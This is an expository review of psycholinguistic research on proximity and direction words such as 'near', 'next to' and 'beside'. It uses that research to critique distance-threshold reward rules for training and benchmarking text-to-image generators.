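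Kluth and colleagues fitted the model to Regier and Carlson's ratings for 337 positions above ten reference objects. The typical error was 0.66 points on a scale from 0 to 9. They also built a version in which attention moves from the located object to the reference object, rather than the reverse, and it predicted the ratings equally well. The close fit therefore doesn't show how people arrive at their ratings, but a developer who only needs to predict ratings can use either version. How steeply the ratings decline is less certain. For an object well above the reference object, the fitted model gives a rating of about 0.75 out of 1 at a lean of 45 degrees, compared with 0.5 on Gapp's line.

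A detector reward could use the model without new measurements by treating the bounding box as the reference object's outline. *Grounded Semantic Composition for Visual Scenes* (2011) applied a version of the model to flat projections of three-dimensional scenes and found that it distinguished the relations in people's descriptions rather well. However, the model rates only how well an object's direction fits a phrase, so it does not help determine how close a cup has to be to count as "near" a plate.

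### A challenge to template theory

In *A Pragmatic Model of Spatial Language*, Vanooteghem and Schaeken (2025) object that template theory does not explain why its regions have the shapes they do and gives no method for turning a position into a rating. They add that it does not explain how listeners use a phrase to find an object or how speakers choose between phrases.

In their alternative, the regions give way to a smooth curve. If θ is the angle between the object's actual direction and the ideal one, the degree to which "to the left" is true is

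$$\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\theta}{\beta}\right)^2\right),$$

where β differs from person to person. A rating is not this degree of truth itself. It reflects how likely a speaker would be to choose the phrase, given the other phrases available, their length and what a listener would conclude from each. If a snack is exactly to the left of a bottle, "to the left" is the only direction phrase that fits, so the probability of choosing it is 1. If the snack is also a little higher, "above and to the left" competes with it, and the rating for plain "to the left" drops.

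This accounts for the old puzzle of why positions exactly in the ideal direction get higher ratings than the decline at other angles would predict. Vanooteghem and Schaeken found moderate evidence for this bonus in ratings from 20 people. The data were about six times as likely if the bonus existed as if it didn't, though some participants showed no effect of angle at all. The researchers tested predictions derived from the model but did not fit it to each person's ratings or compare it with other models, so a different smooth curve might explain the ratings equally well.

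If they are right, a picture can get a mediocre rating even when the phrase accurately describes it, because another phrase would describe it better. A rule that fails such a picture penalizes the generator for the user's poor choice of words in the prompt.

### What a middling rating means

Template theory doesn't specify how to interpret an average rating near the middle of the scale. Speakers may all consider the sentence partly true. Some may accept it while others reject it. Or each speaker may be unsure where the line lies and choose the middle for that reason. The average can't distinguish these possibilities, since a hundred ratings of 5 have the same mean as fifty 1s and fifty 9s. The table of ratings for "near to" contains only averages, so it fits all three.

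Individual answers are more informative, because if speakers disagree, their ratings should split into a high and a low group. Gapp reports a "standard error" of 0.17 for the mean ratings, but 20 people rating on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot produce a standard error that large, so the figure is probably the standard deviation. An even split between 0 and 1 would give a standard deviation of about 0.5. If 0.17 is the standard deviation, most of his students rated middling cases somewhere in the middle, which counts against a division into two confident groups.

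True-or-false questions offer another test, because they force a decision. If speakers disagreed or were unsure, both answers should be common wherever the ratings are middling. When Vanooteghem and Schaeken asked participants to judge the same kind of sentence as true or false, nearly all of them answered "true" on almost every trial. The test positions probably reached more than 70 degrees from the ideal direction, since each of the four main direction phrases had 21 of them, the number of cells on one side of the grid's centre line. People seem to have considered the sentences true but some of the scenes poor examples of them.

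That result would also mean that the 45-degree limit in T2I-CompBench++ rejects many pictures that people consider correct. But the evidence is mixed. The software offered to skip similar trials if a participant kept giving the same answer, which may have made the answers more uniform. In earlier experiments that Vanooteghem and Schaeken review, people answered "true" less often and more slowly at larger angles, as expected if they became less sure. Asking the same person the same question more than once would help settle this, because someone who is unsure should change their answer more often than someone with a firm but unusual view.

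Psychologists distinguish categorisation, which is deciding whether a word applies, from typicality, which is how good an example something is. Richard-Bollans, Gómez Álvarez and Cohn (2020), in *Categorisation, Typicality & Object-Specific Features in Spatial Referring Expressions*, review evidence that the two can rely on different features. In one experiment, Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object three inches across. They considered it more similar to a US quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, because pizzas vary in size and quarters don't.

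Rule writers need to know whether spatial words behave like "pizza" or like "red". A slightly orange red is clearly red but less typical than a pure one. People can make both judgements on the same colour scale, with a threshold for whether the word applies at all. If "near" works this way, a well-placed distance threshold could reproduce people's yes-or-no judgements, though it would ignore how good each example is. If "near" is more like "pizza", and categorisation uses features that typicality does not, no threshold on the typicality scale will reproduce those judgements.

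Richard-Bollans and colleagues expected spatial words to behave like "pizza". They showed 30 English speakers 18 virtual scenes and asked which prepositions fitted each scene. In a separate task, they asked which of two scenes fitted a preposition better. They tested "in", "on", "over", "under", "against" and some related prepositions. Among 49 pairs of scenes, they found none in which people accepted the preposition significantly more often for one scene but judged the other significantly more typical. One pair resembled "red", because everyone who saw a bin under a table or a notepad under a lamp accepted "under", but the bin was the more typical example. The study was small and did not include proximity words.

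For "near", the paper offers only a hypothetical case. One cube is in a bowl and another is beside the bowl. The cube in the bowl is closer to the bowl, but people would probably use "near" for the one outside. A centre-distance rule passes both cubes, and if it gave more points for closeness, it would score the wrong one higher.

### What a threshold does to the curve

A rule that counts an X as "near" the O when it is within 2.1 cells would pass 12 of the 48 positions in Logan and Sadler's ratings of "near". The ratings for those 12 positions range from 4.8 to 8.5, but the rule gives them all the same score. It also ranks some pairs in the wrong order. It passes an X two cells directly below the O, which people rated 4.8, and fails an X two cells to the right and one cell down, which they rated 5.6.

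A stricter threshold of 1.5 cells does better here. It passes the eight positions rated about 6.9 or higher and fails the rest, which are all rated about 6.1 or lower. This gap in ratings arises partly because the grid has no positions between 1.41 and 2 cells away. Objects in generated pictures can be any distance apart, so any threshold will separate some pairs of nearly identical scenes.

The table below uses made-up numbers, including the ratings, to show the effect on training. Five pictures of a cup and a plate form one group, and the rule passes a picture if the centres of the two objects are less than 200 pixels apart. The last column gives each picture's advantage in GRPO.

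| Picture | Distance between centres | Invented rating for "next to" (1–9) | Rule's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 115 pixels | 8.7 | 1 | +0.82 |
| B | 160 pixels | 7.0 | 1 | +0.82 |
| C | 198 pixels | 5.2 | 1 | +0.82 |
| D | 202 pixels | 5.1 | 0 | −1.22 |
| E | 320 pixels | 1.8 | 0 | −1.22 |

Picture A is an ideal case and picture C is barely acceptable, but training reinforces them equally. C and D look alike but get opposite advantages, and D receives the same penalty as E, in which the cup is nowhere near the plate.

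Direction words have the same problem. On Gapp's line, objects at 44 and 46 degrees differ by about 0.02 in acceptability, while objects at 0 and 44 degrees differ by about 0.5. T2I-CompBench++ gives the objects in the first pair different scores and those in the second pair the same score.

Richard-Bollans, Bennett and Cohn (2020), in *Automatic Generation of Typicality Measures for Spatial Language in Grounded Settings*, describe a similar loss in conversation. If a red ball and an orange-red ball lie on a table and someone asks for "the red ball", a listener picks the redder one. A system that has recorded only that both balls count as red cannot make that choice. With a pass-or-fail reward, a generator stops learning about position once every picture in a group passes, even if all of them resemble picture C. A reward that followed the ratings would keep training the generator to place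 the cup closer to the plate. This is an improvement only if the ratings measure how well the picture fits the prompt, and not how well the phrase competes with other phrases.

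## How far counts as near: size, scale and surrounding objects

A rule that passes or fails pictures by distance needs a cutoff, but "near" doesn't imply a fixed distance. In *The influence of geometrical and non-geometrical features*, Van der Zee, Adams and Niemi point out that people can call Mercury near the Sun, at about 30 million miles, and a plant near a window, at 2 centimetres.

Ratings are just as flexible over everyday distances. In *Impact of Scale on the Perception of Proximity as Represented in Latvian* (2023), Zariņa, Šķilters and colleagues showed 25 Latvian speakers 48 photographs of objects such as a ball and an electricity pole, or a pen and a notebook. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each of five words for closeness described the scene. "Near" got mean ratings of 4.1 or 4.2 when the objects were 20 to 25 centimetres apart in small scenes, and 4.1 to 4.3 when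 they were 5 to 6 metres apart in large ones.

"Next to" had a narrower range, but it had no fixed distance either. In scenes without people, objects about 30 centimetres apart scored 4.7 or 4.8 when the scene was large, but objects 20 to 25 centimetres apart scored only 3.3 or 3.5 when it was small. Any threshold in centimetres that accepts the large scenes must also accept the small ones, although people found the phrase a much poorer fit for them. The large scenes probably also contained larger objects, so these ratings don't show whether object size or scene scale made the difference.

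### The size of the objects

Experiments with imagined scenes can vary object size alone. Morrow and Clark found in 1988 that the distance people infer from the verb "approach" depends on how large the objects are. In 2005, Carlson and Covey extended the result to "near" and "far" by asking people to imagine the scene described in a sentence and estimate how far apart two objects were. The estimates depended on object size, whether people estimated from centre to centre or from edge to edge. The edge-to-edge result is more informative because the centres of two large objects are far apart even when the objects touch. It suggests that people also allow large objects a wider gap.

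Carlson and Covey also found the effect for words such as "left", which don't specify distance. The students in Gapp's study had rated "right of" about equally at every distance, so a direction word may lead people to expect a typical distance without making them reject a picture that shows a different one.

However, a larger object doesn't always have a larger region that counts as near it. In *What Counts as By?*, Hund and Plumert (2007) arranged small wooden blocks around a box and asked adults and young children whether each block was "by" the box. Some participants saw a box 5 inches tall and others saw one 15 inches tall; both boxes had a base 5 inches square. Hund and Plumert had predicted a wider region around the tall box, but height didn't affect the answers. The blocks stood on the same flat surface as the box, so perhaps only the width of its base mattered. Seen from the side,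 the tall box has three times the area of the short one, so a rule that measures size by area would give it a wider region.

### Two elephants and two mice

Suppose a rule for "near" requires the centres of two boxes to be less than 150 pixels apart. In one picture, two elephants with boxes 300 pixels wide stand side by side, touching. In another, two mice with boxes 40 pixels wide sit with their centres 140 pixels apart, which leaves a gap of 2.5 body widths. The table also includes the same picture of the mice at twice the width and height, and a mouse touching an elephant.

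| Picture | Distance between centres | Gap | Under 150 pixels? | Distance divided by mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two elephants | 300 pixels | 0 | No | 1 |
| Two mice | 140 pixels | 100 pixels | Yes | 3.5 |
| The same mice, enlarged | 280 pixels | 200 pixels | No | 3.5 |
| A mouse and an elephant | 170 pixels | 0 | No | 1 |

At this size, the fixed threshold rejects two elephants that are touching and accepts them only if their boxes overlap by more than half their width. A generator could also satisfy the rule by drawing touching elephants less than 150 pixels wide, so the rule rewards making the elephants smaller as well as placing them closer together.

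An obvious fix is to divide the distance by the size of the objects. When two boxes touch side by side, the distance between their centres is half of one width plus half of the other, which is the mean of the two widths. The ratio in the last column is therefore 1 for any pair of touching boxes, and enlarging the picture doesn't change it. With a limit of two mean widths, the elephants pass and the mice fail at any magnification.

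The programmer still has to choose which size to divide by. Measured from centre to centre, the mouse touching the elephant is 4.25 mouse widths away from it, but only 0.57 elephant widths. Dividing by the mean width avoids this problem for objects side by side, but if one object is above the other, the programmer has to use their heights instead. Dividing the gap between the outlines by the size of the objects, as *NegT2IBench* does, is simpler because the gap between touching objects is 0 whatever their shape.

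A harder choice is how many object sizes apart two objects can be and still count as near. Kelleher and Costello, in *Applying Computational Models of Spatial Prepositions to Visually Situated Dialog*, report that Gapp set the limit at ten times the size of the reference object in each direction. For two round objects 40 pixels across, that is 400 pixels, while the *NegT2IBench* limit of 0.75 mean radii is 15. The two mice, with their gap of 100 pixels, are near each other by Gapp's definition but far apart by the benchmark's. Even Gapp's limit doesn't count Mercury as near the Sun, since it is about 35 Sun diameters away.

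### A closer rival

Experiments with other objects in the scene suggest that no multiple of object size will work. In *What Factors Shape By Ratings in Relation to Landmarks?*, Hund (2010) again used wooden blocks, each 2.5 inches wide, around a 5-inch box. She divided 36 adults into three groups, and each group saw blocks at two distances from the box. The adults rated how well "by" described the relation between each block and the box, from "very poor" (0) to "very good" (1).

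| Distances of the blocks | Mean rating of the closer blocks | Mean rating of the further blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 inches | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 6 and 12 inches | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 12 and 18 inches | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Blocks 6 inches from the box scored 0.80 when no other blocks were closer and 0.29 when some were, although the box and the positions of the 6-inch blocks were the same in both layouts. Blocks 12 inches away with no others closer scored 0.63, more than twice the score of the 6-inch blocks when other blocks were closer. Since all the blocks were the same size, any distance cutoff that accepts the 12-inch blocks must also accept the 6-inch ones, whether it is measured in inches, pixels or body widths.

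The rating task may explain part of the contrast. People who rate two sets of objects tend to use the scale to tell them apart, which might be why participants gave the further blocks low ratings. This objection applies less to Hund and Plumert's earlier study, where participants could only say whether or not a block was by the box. Adults still accepted blocks at an intermediate distance more often when no other blocks were closer to the box. The 4-year-olds did the same, as did the 3-year-olds at a shorter distance.

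In Hund's study, a block 12 inches from the box was 2.4 box widths away, close to the 2.5 body widths between the mice, and people still rated "by" at 0.63 when no other block was closer. So it is far from certain that a rule for "near" should fail two mice alone in a picture, although a rule for "next to" might. The touching elephants are the clearer mistake. The *NegT2IBench* limit looks much too strict for Hund's layout. If the layout is seen from above, the limit is about 1.6 inches, so the rule would reject even the blocks 3 inches from the box, which people rated at 0.85. This comparison assumes that "by" and "near" have similar limits.

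### A rival landmark

In Hund's layouts, the closer blocks compete with the target block for the description "by the box". A third object can also compete with the box as a landmark for the block. Costello and Kelleher tested this second kind of competition with "near", in the coloured-shape experiment discussed earlier. Most of their pictures included a third shape at one of seven positions, all equally far from the reference object, so they could vary its distance from the located shape without changing its distance from the reference object.

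Ratings for "near" fell when a third shape was present, even when it was on the opposite side of the reference object from the located shape. They fell further when the third shape was close to the located shape. If a cup is between a plate and a bottle, people should be less willing to call the cup near the plate than if the bottle were at the far end of the table.

Van der Zee and colleagues report that Burigo and Coventry found the reverse for the Italian word for "near". Ratings rose when a third object was closer to the located object than to the reference object, as long as it wasn't between them. This disagreement is about rival landmarks, so it doesn't weaken Hund's finding about blocks closer to the box.

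Van der Zee and colleagues tested a different kind of third object, a plain black bar. They showed 174 English- and Finnish-speaking students photographs of two objects, such as a nut and a spanner, on a projection screen. The gap between the objects' boxes was 9 centimetres or 78 centimetres, and some students saw the bar in the gap. On a scale from 1 (highly appropriate) to 7 (highly inappropriate), the words for "near" averaged 1.74 at the small distance and 6.17 at the large one. The bar did not make the objects seem further apart. Ratings of "near" and "far" together were very slightly better with the bar, but the difference could easily be chance. The bar may have had so little effect because a speaker is unlikely to mention it as either the object or the landmark, whereas each of the blocks and coloured shapes could have been either.

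A detector-based reward usually doesn't account for surrounding objects. In Jiang and colleagues' system, the detector searches only for the objects named in the prompt. If the prompt asks for a cup near a plate and the generator adds a bottle right beside the cup, the bottle isn't included in the reward calculation.

### A formula for relative proximity

Kelleher and Costello turned the effect of rival landmarks into a formula, which they used in a robot that follows spoken instructions such as "pick up the blue ball near the red ball". For each possible landmark *L*, the model first calculates an absolute proximity at every point *P* in the scene:

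$$\mathrm{prox}_{\mathrm{abs}}(L,P) = \left(1 - \frac{d(L,P)}{d_{\max}(L)}\right)\cdot \mathrm{salience}(L).$$

Here $d(L,P)$ is the distance from the landmark to the point, and $d_{\max}(L)$ is the distance from the landmark to the furthest point in the scene. The part in brackets is 1 at the landmark and falls linearly to 0 at that furthest point. Salience measures how prominent the landmark is, from 0 to 1. It is the average of a visual part, which depends on the landmark's size and how central it is to the viewer's attention, and a conversational part, which depends on how recently someone mentioned it. Kelleher and Costello chose the average for convenience and say they had no evidence for preferring it to other ways of combining the two parts.

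The model then subtracts the absolute proximity of the strongest rival landmark:

$$\mathrm{prox}_{\mathrm{rel}}(P,L) = \mathrm{prox}_{\mathrm{abs}}(L,P) - \max_{L_X \neq L}\,\mathrm{prox}_{\mathrm{abs}}(L_X,P).$$

Suppose a plate, a cup and a bottle stand in a row on a table that fills a strip 1,000 pixels long, and all have a salience of 1. The plate is 300 pixels from the left end, the cup 450 and the bottle 900. The furthest point from the plate is 700 pixels away, so the cup's absolute proximity to the plate is $1 - 150/700$, or about 0.79. Its absolute proximity to the bottle is 0.5, and subtracting this gives a relative proximity to the plate of 0.29. Moving the bottle to 500 pixels raises the cup's absolute proximity to the bottle to 0.9. The cup's relative proximity to the plate then falls to −0.11, although neither the cup nor the plate has moved, because the cup is now nearer to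 the bottle.

To decide whether an object is near a landmark, the program applies a threshold to the relative proximity. The robot's version also requires the landmark to score higher than the next-best one by a minimum margin, and otherwise treats the point as ambiguous. When a point is far from every landmark, usually none has that margin, so the model excludes the point without needing a maximum distance for "near".

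Kelleher and Costello tested the formula on the ratings of coloured shapes from their earlier experiment. Averaged over the seven positions of the third shape, the correlation with the mean ratings was 0.93 for distance alone and 0.99 for relative proximity. With only six pictures for each position, the improvement was not statistically reliable for any single position. But over all 42 pictures with a third shape, relative proximity came closer to people's ratings in 28 and distance alone in 14, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

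The size of the effect fits the formula less well. Kelleher and Costello also estimated how strongly each participant's ratings responded to distance from the reference object and distance from the third shape. The average coefficients were −2.17 and +0.13 respectively, and the second was negative for two of the 12 participants. If both distances were in the same units, a step away from the reference object mattered about 17 times as much as a step towards the third shape. But when all the shapes are equally salient, the formula gives the two distances similar weights. Its predictions can still correlate highly with the ratings, because correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together, not how large the changes are. The experiment therefore supports including the rival landmark in a rule for "near" but not subtracting its full proximity.

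### The scale of the scene

Dividing by $d_{\max}$ makes distance relative to the scene instead of the objects. This fits Hund and Plumert's observation that people may call two places near each other in a big city but not in a small town, even though the distance is the same. They add that the places in between may explain part of the difference, since two places a mile apart in a small town are likely to have many others between them.

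The frame is the most convenient substitute for the scene in a generated picture, but using it again makes the result depend on how closely the picture is cropped. If the picture of the table extends 500 pixels further to the right, the furthest point from the plate is 1,200 pixels away and the cup's absolute proximity rises from 0.79 to about 0.88, although nothing on the table has moved. Dividing by object size avoids this but also removes any effect of the scene's real scale, so neither divisor works for every picture.

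Judgements about places on a map show how people use "near" when they can't rely on object size. Researchers have studied nearness between places since at least 1991 (Fisher and Orf 1991; Worboys 2001). Van der Zee and colleagues distinguish these larger spaces, which people learn gradually, from small spaces where people can see and handle everything at once.

Hall and Jones, in *Cultural and Language Influences on the Interpretation of Spatial Prepositions*, collected ratings of "near" for photo captions, with image search in mind. A search for pictures "in London" will miss one captioned "Near Big Ben" unless the software has a rough estimate of the area the caption covers. Hall, Smart and Jones (2010), in *Interpreting Spatial Language in Image Captions*, had already built a program that interprets such captions using data collected from people.

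Hall and Jones gave participants a map and a caption that read "This photo was taken in ____, which is near", followed by a place name. Participants rated 16 Welsh places as candidates for the blank, from 1 to 9. There were 24 participants in the United Kingdom, 49 in the United States and 35 in Austria, who worked in German. The map showed every place as a dot, which removed the influence of size. A rule that divides by object size can't be applied to dots, but people had no trouble with the task. Distance was the main influence on their ratings, while direction and road connections had no significant effect.

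The participants agreed about the extremes but differed about the places in between. Aberthin had a median rating of 9 in all three countries. Colwinston had a median of 5 in the United Kingdom, 4 in Austria and 2 in the United States. Even among the British participants, the middle half of Colwinston's ratings covered three points on the scale. The British and American ratings differed significantly for six of the 16 places. Hall and Jones attributed this to local knowledge rather than culture, partly because the differences followed no consistent pattern. Ratings could differ for one place but not for another at a similar distance. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary local knowledge separately from country.

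They then compared the ratings with three simple models. One used straight-line distance, one used distance by road, and one divided the map into rings for "near", "somehow near" and "not near". They counted a model as a good fit if its typical error was at most 2 points at any place and 12 points over all 16. None of the models met this standard for "near" in any country, and a different one came closest in each. Everybody within a country had the same word, map and task, so much of the error must come from differences between people. A single threshold could not match all of their judgements, whatever units it used.

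### Purpose

Hall and Jones told participants that they were labelling a photo, because the purpose of a description affects how people interpret it. A photo caption can helpfully say that a village is near a well-known town even when the same description would mislead someone walking there. Ease of travel doesn't determine nearness, however. Van der Zee and colleagues quote an example from the linguistics literature in which a house is "nearby" but takes a long time to reach because the speaker has to go the long way round.

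Whether something counts as near also depends on what the objects can do. Costello and Kelleher mention that "near" means something quite different for a bomb than for other objects of the same size. Someone 20 metres from a bomb is dangerously near it, but few people would say that someone 20 metres from a suitcase was near the suitcase. If the bomb looks like a suitcase, pictures of the two scenes have the same bounding boxes, gap, frame and ratio of distance to size, so a rule that uses only these measurements must give both pictures the same score.

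## How near, next to and beside differ

T2I-CompBench++ applies the same distance test to "next to", "near" and "on the side of", but in many scenes people would accept one word for closeness and not another. In each row of the table, the second scene differs from the first in only one way.

| What changes | First scene | Second scene | Effect on the words | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | A pen lies 2 centimetres from a notebook | The pen lies 25 centimetres away | "Near" still fits well, "next to" less well | Rating study, web corpus |
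| What is in between | Two houses have a lawn between them | A third house stands on the lawn | "Near" still fits, "next to" doesn't | Intuition |
| Direction | A cup stands to the left of a plate | The cup hangs from a hook, just as far above the plate | "Near" still fits, "next to" and "beside" don't | Intuition, used in a computer model |
| Contact | A broom leans on a wall | The broom stands a centimetre from the wall | "Against" no longer fits, the other words do | Intuition, partly backed by a diagram study |

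The evidence is strongest for distance. In Zariņa and colleagues' study, Latvian speakers rated "near" clearly higher than "next to" when the objects in a small scene were 20 to 25 centimetres apart. English speakers seem to make a similar distinction. Aflaki (2022) reports in *Context-sensitive interpretation of natural language location descriptions* that "next to" and "beside" meant shorter distances than "near" in Carlson and Covey's experiment with imagined scenes.

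"Next to" also suggests that nothing of the same kind is in between. A lawn between two houses doesn't matter, but a third house does, as does the third student in the photograph that Yang and colleagues describe. A detector could help because it returns a box for every house it finds. The rule would only have to check whether another house's box lies between the two it is comparing.

Platonov and colleagues assume that two objects are next to each other only if they are close together and at about the same height, and their model of the phrase requires both. Some linguists class "beside" as a direction word because it refers to an object's side, while others class it as a proximity word. Rigo and colleagues' rule for "next" requires one object to be to the left or right of the other, whereas the centre-distance test accepts any direction.

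Objects can be near, next to or beside each other without touching. *Identifying and modelling polysemous senses of spatial prepositions in referring expressions* (Richard-Bollans, Gómez Álvarez and Cohn, 2023) suggests that "next to", "near", "by" and "at" may be purely geometric counterparts of "against", which depends on how objects interact physically as well as on where they are. Many computer models of prepositions accordingly have separate features for contact and distance.

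### Nine prepositions around three London landmarks

Aflaki used the web to find out how far from a landmark people still use each of nine prepositions. The landmarks were Buckingham Palace, Hyde Park and Trafalgar Square. For each landmark, Aflaki took named places from OpenStreetMap within 2 kilometres (3 for Hyde Park), dropped names shared by several branches, such as McDonald's, and kept the 100 places with the most Google results. A program then searched for every combination of place, preposition and landmark, such as "National Gallery near Trafalgar Square". Aflaki removed irrelevant results by hand, which left 5,239 descriptions.

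Aflaki measured distances from boundary to boundary, so a place inside the landmark had a distance of 0. For each preposition, Aflaki plotted a running total of its mentions from the closest place to the furthest. The curve climbs steeply at distances where people often use the word and flattens where they hardly use it. Aflaki called the point where it flattens the acceptance threshold. These are the thresholds, in metres, for the five words about closeness. A dash means there was too little data or the curve never flattened.

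| Preposition | Buckingham Palace | Hyde Park | Trafalgar Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to | 903 | – | – |
| near | – | 341 | 347 |
| next to | 358 | – | 87 |
| adjacent to | 265 | – | 55 |
| beside | 17 | – | – |

At Trafalgar Square, the threshold for "near" is four times as far out as the one for "next to". At Buckingham Palace, the curve for "near" was still rising beyond 1,100 metres. *What Do You Mean You're in Trafalgar Square?* (Aflaki, Stock and colleagues, 2022), a published version of the study, emphasises that people use "next to" over a large range of distances, in contrast to "beside". The figure for "beside" is uncertain, however, because the word never occurred with Hyde Park and was rare with Trafalgar Square, where it was always used at 50 metres or less.

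The method makes the exact thresholds uncertain. Aflaki defined "flat" as a slope of less than 5 degrees because that looked right on the graphs. But the slope depends on the number of mentions per metre, so a common word's curve will tend to stay above 5 degrees for longer than a rare word's, even if people accept both words at the same distances. If a word was so rare that its curve never reached 5 degrees, the program used the curve's average slope as the cutoff instead.

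People can also describe places loosely on the web. The threshold for "in" at Trafalgar Square was 188 metres, because people described a theatre and an embassy well outside the square as being in it. Some of the more distant uses of "next to" may be equally loose. At every landmark, the most frequent uses of "next to" and "close to" were within about 100 metres, so the words differ mainly in the longest distances at which people will use them.

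### Twenty-four prepositions and 55 diagrams

In *An Empirical Study of the Semantic Similarity of Geospatial Prepositions*, Aflaki, Stock and colleagues (2023) directly compared the meanings of 24 prepositions. They took 720 phrases, 30 for each preposition, from websites and from the location notes of New Zealand soil, plant, insect and fungus collections. They replaced place names with general terms, as in "beside the lake". They then recruited 921 people through an online marketplace for small tasks to match the phrases to 55 simple diagrams of a red object and a blue one. For each phrase, 30 people each chose up to three diagrams and stated how strongly they agreed with each choice.

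Each preposition received 55 average scores, one per diagram. The researchers sorted the prepositions into clusters in 20 ways and counted how often each pair ended up in the same cluster. "Near", "next to", "adjacent to" and "outside" formed one group. "Beside" and "close to" formed another, some distance away.

The groups differed mostly in shape. The top three diagrams for "near" and "next to" all showed two compact areas. For "beside", two of the top three showed a line and an area, like a house beside a river. "Next to" and "beside" were also used for parallel lines, such as a path along a road. In a further sample of 87 phrases for each word, only 3% of those with "near" linked two lines, compared with 31% of those with "close to".

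The study also supports the intuition about contact. For "near", "close to" and "next to", diagrams with a gap between the objects scored higher than diagrams in which they touched. For "adjacent to", the touching diagrams scored higher, and for "beside", both kinds scored the same. A rule for "next to" that required contact would therefore be too strict.

Aflaki and colleagues point out that their method can make words look more alike than they are. The diagrams had no scale, so participants could not show that "near" covers a greater distance than "next to". The diagrams also showed everything from above and left out surrounding objects, so the study could not test contrasts that depend on height or a third house. The London study measured distance but not shape, so the two studies complement each other.

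### What "near" suggests when "next to" was available

When a speaker says that a cup is near a plate, the listener may conclude that there is some distance between them, because the speaker could have said "next to" if the cup were right beside the plate. Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature. The word "near" does not itself require any distance, since the speaker can add "in fact, it's right next to it" without contradiction.

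Ullman, Xu and Goodman (2016), in *The Pragmatics of Spatial Language*, model such reasoning in three steps. A literal listener considers every location *s* where the utterance *u* is true. A speaker prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the right location. A pragmatic listener then works out which location would have made the speaker choose *u*:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\,P(s), \qquad P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto P_{L_0}(s \mid u)\,P(u), \qquad P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\,P(s).$$

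Here $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if the utterance is true at *s* and 0 otherwise, and $P(s)$ and $P(u)$ are the prior probabilities of the location and the utterance. (In the full model, the speaker is also satisfied if the listener's guess is within 20 pixels of the right location.)

Suppose the cup is equally likely to be right beside the plate or a little further away. "Next to" is true only of the closer position, while "near" is true of both. A literal listener who hears "near" gives each position a probability of 1/2. If the cup is right beside the plate, "next to" would lead this listener to the right position with certainty and "near" only half the time, so the speaker says "next to" with probability 2/3 and "near" with probability 1/3. If the cup is further away, the speaker has to say "near". A pragmatic listener who hears "near" therefore gives the closer position a probability of

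$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = \frac14.$$

The word has halved the probability that the cup is right beside the plate, without ruling it out.

Ullman and colleagues tested their model on 49 people, who clicked on city maps to guess where a flower grew. When the hint was "in the Blue Quarter" and the plaza was elsewhere, 59% of the guesses fell in the middle ninth of the quarter. When the plaza was inside the quarter, only 8% did, as if people reasoned that the speaker would have mentioned the plaza if the flower grew in the middle. Guesses for "near" also shifted with the layout of the other regions. The pragmatic listener matched people's guesses better than the literal one for 26 of the 28 combinations of map and hint.

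This supports the general idea that descriptions compete, but the experiment didn't include "next to". It also provides little evidence that "in" competes with "near", because the model's definition of "near" already excludes locations inside the region.

The evidence is mixed on whether speakers prefer a more specific term, such as "next to", over "near" for the very closest places. Aflaki found few uses of "near" for the closest places around Hyde Park and Buckingham Palace, which fits such a preference. Fisher and Orf had found a similar gap on a university campus in 1991. But Aflaki found no gap at Trafalgar Square, and suggests that the difference may depend on how open a place is and how clear its boundaries are. In Logan and Sadler's ratings of "near to", the positions right next to the O scored highest.

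These results are compatible, because the web data show which word people choose and the ratings show which words they accept. Platonov and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement separately. Annotators first picked the best preposition for an object and then marked all the others that applied, since people prefer more informative words, such as "on" rather than "near" for a book on a table. The researchers then trained their models on both kinds of answer together because they had too little data to separate them. Anyone designing a reward for "near" has to make the same choice. A cup right beside the plate should pass if the reward is based on whether people accept "near", but a cup with a small gap should score slightly higher if the reward is based on whether they would choose "near".

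### The bicycle and the house

People usually describe the position of a smaller, more movable object by reference to a larger, more stable one. In Herskovits's example, it sounds natural to say that the bicycle is near Mary's house, but odd to say that Mary's house is near the bicycle. This example rests on a linguist's intuition, but Aflaki's web searches fit it. Before settling on the three landmarks, Aflaki tried several others, including Nelson's Column and Cleopatra's Needle, and found too few descriptions that used them as reference objects. Aflaki attributes this to the monuments' small size and to some other landmarks' lack of popularity.

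A distance test does not capture this preference, and neither do the first steps of Platonov and colleagues' model of "near". Those steps divide the distance between the objects by the sum of their sizes, so swapping the objects does not change the result. Kelleher and Costello's formula is an exception because it includes the landmark's prominence but not the located object's.

This mismatch is less serious for image generation than it looks. If a picture shows a bicycle near a house, "the house is near the bicycle" is also true of it, and sounds odd mainly because speakers would usually describe the scene the other way round. So it is defensible for a rule to give the picture the same score for both prompts. Still, someone who asks for "a house near a bicycle" may have an unusual scene in mind, perhaps with a giant bicycle sculpture as the landmark, and the rule gives a model no incentive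 to draw it.

For direction words, Huang and colleagues wrote prompts with the nouns swapped. Doing the same for "near" would not have tested anything new, because the same picture would pass the centre-distance test for both versions.

### One layout for every proximity prompt

A generator can satisfy the distance test for "near", "next to" and "on the side of" by placing two objects side by side with a small gap each time. This follows from the rule and is not a measured effect of training. For all three phrases, the test would also accept a cup directly above a plate at the same distance, or a cup and a plate that far apart with a smaller cup between them.

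No single threshold works for both "near" and "next to". One generous enough for "near" passes pictures in which the objects are too far apart for "next to", while one strict enough for "next to" fails good pictures of "near". At Trafalgar Square, Aflaki's thresholds were 87 metres for "next to" and 347 metres for "near", so a limit of 200 metres for both would have made both errors.

The rule can also push a generator towards a single layout. Suppose that, for the prompt "a cup near a plate", four of eight pictures show the cup right beside the plate and four show it a little further away. All four close pictures pass, but only two of the others do. In GRPO, each passing picture gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failing one −1.73. The close pictures average +0.58 and the more distant ones −0.58, so training favours the close layout even though all eight pictures might be good examples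 of "near". The penalty for drifting from the reference model slows this change, but the reward does not preserve the difference between the words.

A developer could reply that many users treat the words as interchangeable, and some evidence supports this. The diagram study put "near" and "next to" in the same group, and Aflaki and colleagues themselves write that a restaurant "next to" a bridge and one "beside" it are in the same location. Someone who asks for a cup near a plate will rarely complain that the cup is too close. When a request names two compact objects and gives no other details, the single layout is a safe choice for all three phrases.

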